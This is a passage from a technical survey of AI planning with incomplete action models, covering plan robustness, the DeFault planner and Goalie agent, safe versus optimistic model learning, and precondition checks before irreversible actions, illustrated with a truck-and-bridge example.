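| no | no | works | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The robustness is 0.75 with equal weights and 0.55 if the writer is 90% sure that the first action has the precondition. These figures use the generous convention, under which a failed action changes nothing. Under the strict convention, they would be 0.5 and 0.1.

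The choice of convention matters a great deal in the bridge example. Suppose the only unknown is whether crossing requires an empty truck, and consider a plan with five actions: load, cross, drive to B, drive to C, unload. Under the generous convention, the plan has a robustness of 1 because it works in both cases. If the crossing succeeds, the truck is already at C, so the two drives are impossible and change nothing. If the barrier stops the truck, the drives take it to C by road. But if the bridge would instead collapse under a loaded truck, the plan works only if there is no load limit.

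A plan from a safe model has a robustness of 1 even under the strict convention, because it works in every model that fits the trajectories. For other plans, robustness depends on weights that cannot be estimated from successful trajectories. If an action has ten unmet candidate preconditions, each with the default weight of one half, its computed chance of being applicable is 1 in 1,024, even if none of the ten is a real precondition. Hwang and Won faced the same problem when they kept several model repairs and had to decide how to weight each one.

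### What it costs to find a robust plan

Nguyen and colleagues prove that even calculating the robustness of one given plan is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions and at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

To find a plan with a required robustness, they translate the task into *conformant probabilistic planning*, where the agent is unsure of the initial state and observes nothing while acting. The planner looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability. Each unknown becomes a hidden yes/no fact that never changes. For example, "picking up requires a light ball" is true in some of the possible initial states and false in others. Each action has one conditional effect for every combination of its own unknowns, so an action with two unknowns has four and an action with ten has 1,024. A plan reaches the required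 robustness if and only if its translated version reaches the goal with at least that probability.

They tested this with the planner Probabilistic-FF. In one domain, robots load heavy containers onto trucks. There is a 0.7 probability that all robots from a given manufacturer share a fault, so if one fails, trying another from the same manufacturer is useless, but one from a different manufacturer may succeed. With robots from k manufacturers, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

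With five manufacturers available and a required robustness of 0.3, the planner found a 48-action plan in about 246 seconds. For 0.4, it took about 551 seconds to find a 66-action plan, which used all five manufacturers although two would have given 0.51. A robustness of 0.9 was impossible because all five give only 0.83. When the researchers inserted unknowns at random into standard domains, the planner often had no good way to make a plan more robust and struggled to reach the required level in time.

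Later planners avoid the translation. Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, estimate robustness from a lower and an upper bound and use the estimates to guide the search. In most of the domains they tested, their planner, PISA, found better plans in less time than an earlier planner for incomplete models. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017) describes an extension that also uses successful past plans to make new plans more robust and to reduce the work of writing the model.

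### Gaps that nobody has listed

Robustness covers only the gaps on the list. If nobody suspects that the bridge has a load limit, the three-action plan has a robustness of 1.

A teacher's behaviour can show that a planning model is missing something. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot that delivers objects from a 3D printer. The teacher applies coolant to a hot object before delivering it. The robot's model does not include temperature, so this step seems unnecessary. If the teacher always chooses the most efficient plan, the model must lack something that makes the step necessary.

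Their program searches for the smallest additions to the model under which each of the teacher's plans works, contains no unnecessary action and is at least as good as any alternative. If several models meet these conditions, the robot looks for a plan that works in as many of them as possible.

The same test could help at the bridge. If a recorded driver took a package from A to C through B, the optimistic model contains a plan that is one action shorter, so the detour needs an explanation. The agent could notice this even if it had no way to describe the load, and before any loaded truck had tried to cross. But the inference assumes that the driver would have taken the shorter route if it had been possible. If the driver went through B out of habit, the agent would infer a condition that does not exist.

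### DeFault: counting the ways a plan can fail

*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents a planner called DeFault, which works from a list of possible preconditions and effects, and an agent called Goalie, which carries out DeFault's plans. It compares planning that accounts for gaps in the action model with planning that ignores them.

DeFault searches optimistically, assuming that possible preconditions are absent, that helpful possible effects occur and that harmful ones do not. As it builds a plan, it attaches to each fact and action a *failure explanation*, a logical formula describing the models in which that fact is false or that action fails. The paper's example has three actions, p and q are true at the start, and the goal is g.

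| Action | Needs | Changes | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | p, q | nothing | may need r, may make r true, may make p false |
| b | p | makes r true and p false | may make q false |
| c | r | makes g true | may need q |

DeFault works through the plan a, b, c in order:

1. Action a fails if it needs r, because r is false at the start.
2. Action b fails if a has failed or has made p false.
3. Action c fails if b has failed, or if b has made q false and c needs q.

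Five unknowns give 32 models, and the plan fails in 26 of them and works in 6. Whether a makes r true doesn't matter, because b makes it true anyway.

Counting models is slow on large problems, so DeFault can count *diagnoses* instead. A diagnosis is a minimal set of unknowns that is enough to make the plan fail. This plan has three: a needs r; a makes p false; and b makes q false while c needs q. A diagnosis with one unknown covers half of all models, and one with two covers a quarter, so DeFault first compares the number of one-unknown diagnoses and looks at larger ones only to break ties. It uses this comparison mainly to choose between partial plans that look equally close to the goal. When Weber and Bryce informally tried giving robustness priority over closeness, the planner could solve only much smaller problems.

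### Goalie: learning during execution

Goalie cannot directly observe whether an action failed. If the state changes, it concludes that the action succeeded, rules out every possible precondition that was unmet when it acted, and notes which possible effects occurred. If the state stays the same, either an unmet possible precondition is actually required or the action succeeded without changing the state, and Goalie records both possibilities.

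Goalie combines these records with the failure explanations. It replans when its records imply that the next action must fail or that an earlier one must have failed. If the next action might fail but isn't certain to, Goalie tries it, because trying actions is its only way to learn about them.

In their experiments, Weber and Bryce added unknowns to each action in four domains with a probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Some tasks had up to 10,000 unknowns. In one domain, bridges connect the squares of a grid, and a troll living under a bridge may take the agent's treasure. Weber and Bryce compared several versions of DeFault with one that ignored the unknowns and just looked for a short plan.

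Before any execution, planning around the gaps gave better plans but solved fewer problems. The version that counted only one-unknown diagnoses found a plan that worked in more of the possible models in 629 cases, compared with 155 for the version that ignored the gaps. But it solved only 1,075 problems, while the version that ignored the gaps solved 1,751. POND, a conformant planner given translated versions of the problems, solved 232.

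Goalie then carried out plans from these two versions, learning and replanning the same way in both cases, so only the planning differed. Weber and Bryce report that planning around the gaps tended to reduce failures and replans, as well as the number of actions on tasks that needed close to 100 actions. They published these results only as scatter plots, without averages.

Weber (2012), in *Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains*, reports the average number of actions in a follow-up experiment on the same four domains. Planning around the gaps saved some actions, but not many. Across 14 combinations of domain and amount of incompleteness, the agent that ignored the gaps needed about 20% more actions than the agent that planned around them in four, 10% more in two, the same number in six and 10% fewer in two.

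The timing results conflict. In the scatter plots, ignoring the gaps could be up to ten times as fast as planning around them on tasks that took more than ten seconds. In Weber's averages, however, planning around the gaps was faster in 13 of the 14 combinations.

Both experiments assume that an action with an unmet precondition changes nothing, so their failures resemble the barrier rather than the collapsing bridge. Reducing failures might matter much more where a failure can be permanent.

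### Asking before acting

Weber also let Goalie question an expert. One version asked about every unknown before it planned. Another used the failure explanations to choose its questions, and started to act only when it had a plan that could not fail in any remaining model.

To choose a question, this second version scores each unknown by adding up 1/n² for every diagnosis that contains it, where n is the number of unknowns in that diagnosis. In the example with actions a, b and c, the questions "does a need r?" and "does a make p false?" score 1 each. The questions about q score 1/4 each, and the agent never asks whether a makes r true.

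The table adds up the results over four domains and four levels of incompleteness. The last column gives the range of the 16 averages.

| Strategy | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 1,598 | 0 |
| Ask about everything first | 2,862 | 29–233 |
| Ask about likely causes of failure | 2,473 | 1–18 |

Choosing questions by diagnosis kept most of the advantage of full information while asking only a small fraction of the questions. The agent needs an optimistic model to find a promising plan, and it then resolves the uncertainties that affect that plan.

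The gap between the first two rows overstates the value of avoiding failures, because planning with a complete model is also easier and each run had a time limit. The expert was always right, and consulting it carried no penalty. Still, this is the closest these experiments come to comparing certainty before acting with learning from failure on the same tasks. The certainty came from an expert's answers rather than from a safe model learned from trajectories, and none of the experiments compares a safe learner with a replanning agent.

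### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines parts that researchers have studied separately. It uses guaranteed plans where they exist and limits experiments to tasks for which the safe model yields no plan.

1. Plan with the safe model. If there is a plan, carry it out and monitor it.
2. If there is none, plan with an optimistic model. Mark each action that the safe model does not permit in the state where the plan uses it.
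3. Before a marked action, list every state in which the attempt could leave the agent, including the results of failure. Go ahead only if the safe model contains a plan from each of these states to the goal or back to the starting point.
4. If an action does not pass this test, look for a different plan, ask someone who knows, or refuse the task.
5. After each attempt, update both models with what happened and return to step 1.

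Suppose every recorded trip from A through B to C was made with an empty truck, but drivers have carried packages in the other direction. The safe model requires an empty truck on both stretches, so it has no plan for delivering a package from A to C. The optimistic model allows two plans, one across the bridge and one along the road.

The crossing fails the test if the listed outcomes include a collapse. The drive to B passes if a truck that cannot manage the road stays at A, because the safe model already allows a loaded truck to drive back from B to A. The truck reaches B, so the agent deletes the condition Loaded = no from that stretch. By the same reasoning, the truck continues to C. The safe model then contains a plan for this delivery.

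Unlike a purely conservative agent, this one can learn to solve more tasks by itself. Each marked action that succeeds expands the safe model as a teacher's demonstration would, so the same limit applies. In the domain with 30 actions and 20 variables, there can be at most 630 such successes, but the number of failed attempts has no limit that small.

### Where the guarantee ends

Every plan from step 1 keeps its guarantee, and the agent acts without one only for the marked action. If the action succeeds, the new record is as reliable as the old ones and the safe model remains safe. If it fails and leaves the agent in one of the listed states, the plan from there has a guarantee again. If it leaves the agent in any other state, the agent has no guarantee.

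Compiling the list is the hard part, because a safe model describes an action only in states where it permits the action, and marked actions are by definition taken outside those states. Successful trajectories do not fill this gap, because they contain no failed attempts. The missing knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as an engineer who knows how the bridge would fail or records of earlier failures. An agent that assumes failed actions change nothing will let the loaded truck onto the bridge.

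A way back must also remain after the attempt, so the description of each listed state must include the fuel level and the amount left of anything else the attempt uses up. The agent must be able to observe which listed state it has reached, because each may need a different return plan.

If the list is only probably complete, the total risk grows with each attempt. If each attempt independently has a 0.98 probability of leaving a way back, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts is irreversible is about 33%. Moldovan and Abbeel's method has the same weakness, because its limit applies to each policy rather than to the whole mission.

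The earlier break-even example gives an idea of how reliable the test has to be. A solved task is worth 10, the safe planner refuses 20% of solvable tasks, a failure that can be mended costs 1 and a permanent one costs 100. Suppose half of the refused tasks have a plan that passes the test, and half of those plans succeed while the others bring the agent back without a delivery. The average value per task then rises from 8 to

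*8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1) = 8.45*

If more than about 9% of the failures that the test classifies as recoverable turn out to be permanent, the gain disappears and the agent does better by refusing.

### Checking only before irreversible actions

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) uses a similar division of labour in an execution algorithm for robots whose plans come from an untrusted planner, such as a large language model. Some existing planners assume convenient facts while planning but verify every precondition before acting, which can require a lot of sensing. Others, such as FF-Replan, act without verification, which reduces sensing but offers no protection before an irreversible step.

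With the new algorithm, the robot provably never performs an irreversible action whose precondition is false, whatever plan it receives, as long as its sensor evidence is sound. If the planner is also complete, the robot always stops within a bounded time, either with the goal verified or in a justified hold. RFF, by contrast, limits only how often an agent must replan and does not protect against dead ends.

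With a learned model, the robot can verify only the preconditions in that model, and somebody must have identified the irreversible actions. If the model of the bridge lacks the condition Loaded = no, the only precondition left to verify is TruckAt = A, which is true, so the check passes. A safe learned model would include the missing condition, because it contains every real precondition. With both models, an agent could use the optimistic one for actions it can undo and require every condition in the safe one for the rest.

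### Why monitor a plan that cannot fail?

If all the assumptions behind a safe model hold, monitoring a guaranteed plan wastes effort, because every observed state matches the prediction and no observation changes what the agent does. In Boutilier's terms, checking for a failed precondition has zero value because the probability of one is zero.

However, the agent cannot confirm from its trajectories that the assumptions hold. In robotics, treating actions as deterministic is often a simplification. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) describes deterministic models of a robot's skills as a common source of inaccuracy, which robots handle by replanning.

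Even a small doubt can justify an easy check. In the earlier flooded-road example, a warning improved the outcome from 2 to 8. If there is a 1% chance that the road has flooded since the trajectories were recorded, a perfect check raises the expected outcome by 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. The truck should look at the road if looking reduces the outcome by 0.05, but should not request a special inspection that reduces it by 0.5.

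The agent can also use uneventful monitoring to estimate how far it can rely on its assumptions. If mismatches are independent and 299 monitored actions pass without one, the agent can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such actions lead to a mismatch. This gives the agent little information about actions it has rarely used or about changes that have not happened yet.

A mismatch is more significant during a guaranteed plan than during an optimistic one. An optimistic agent expects some of its guesses to be wrong, but a mismatch during a guaranteed plan means that either an assumption behind the guarantee is false or the sensor reading is wrong. Until the agent knows which, it has less reason to trust its other guaranteed plans.

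The right response depends on the cause. If somebody has moved the package to B, the safe action model is still correct, so the agent can plan again with it. The new plan will work as long as nothing else interferes. If the road has flooded, the old recordings no longer describe it, and the agent should stop using them for that road.

If a sensor error has caused the agent to delete a precondition, replanning with the same model may lead to the same failure. Suppose one empty crossing was wrongly recorded as loaded. The safe model now permits loaded crossings, and the barrier then stops a loaded truck. The learning rule cannot restore the condition by itself, but if the agent has kept its trajectories, it can look for the records that led it to delete Loaded = no. It will find a single crossing, which it can set aside before relearning the model from the rest.
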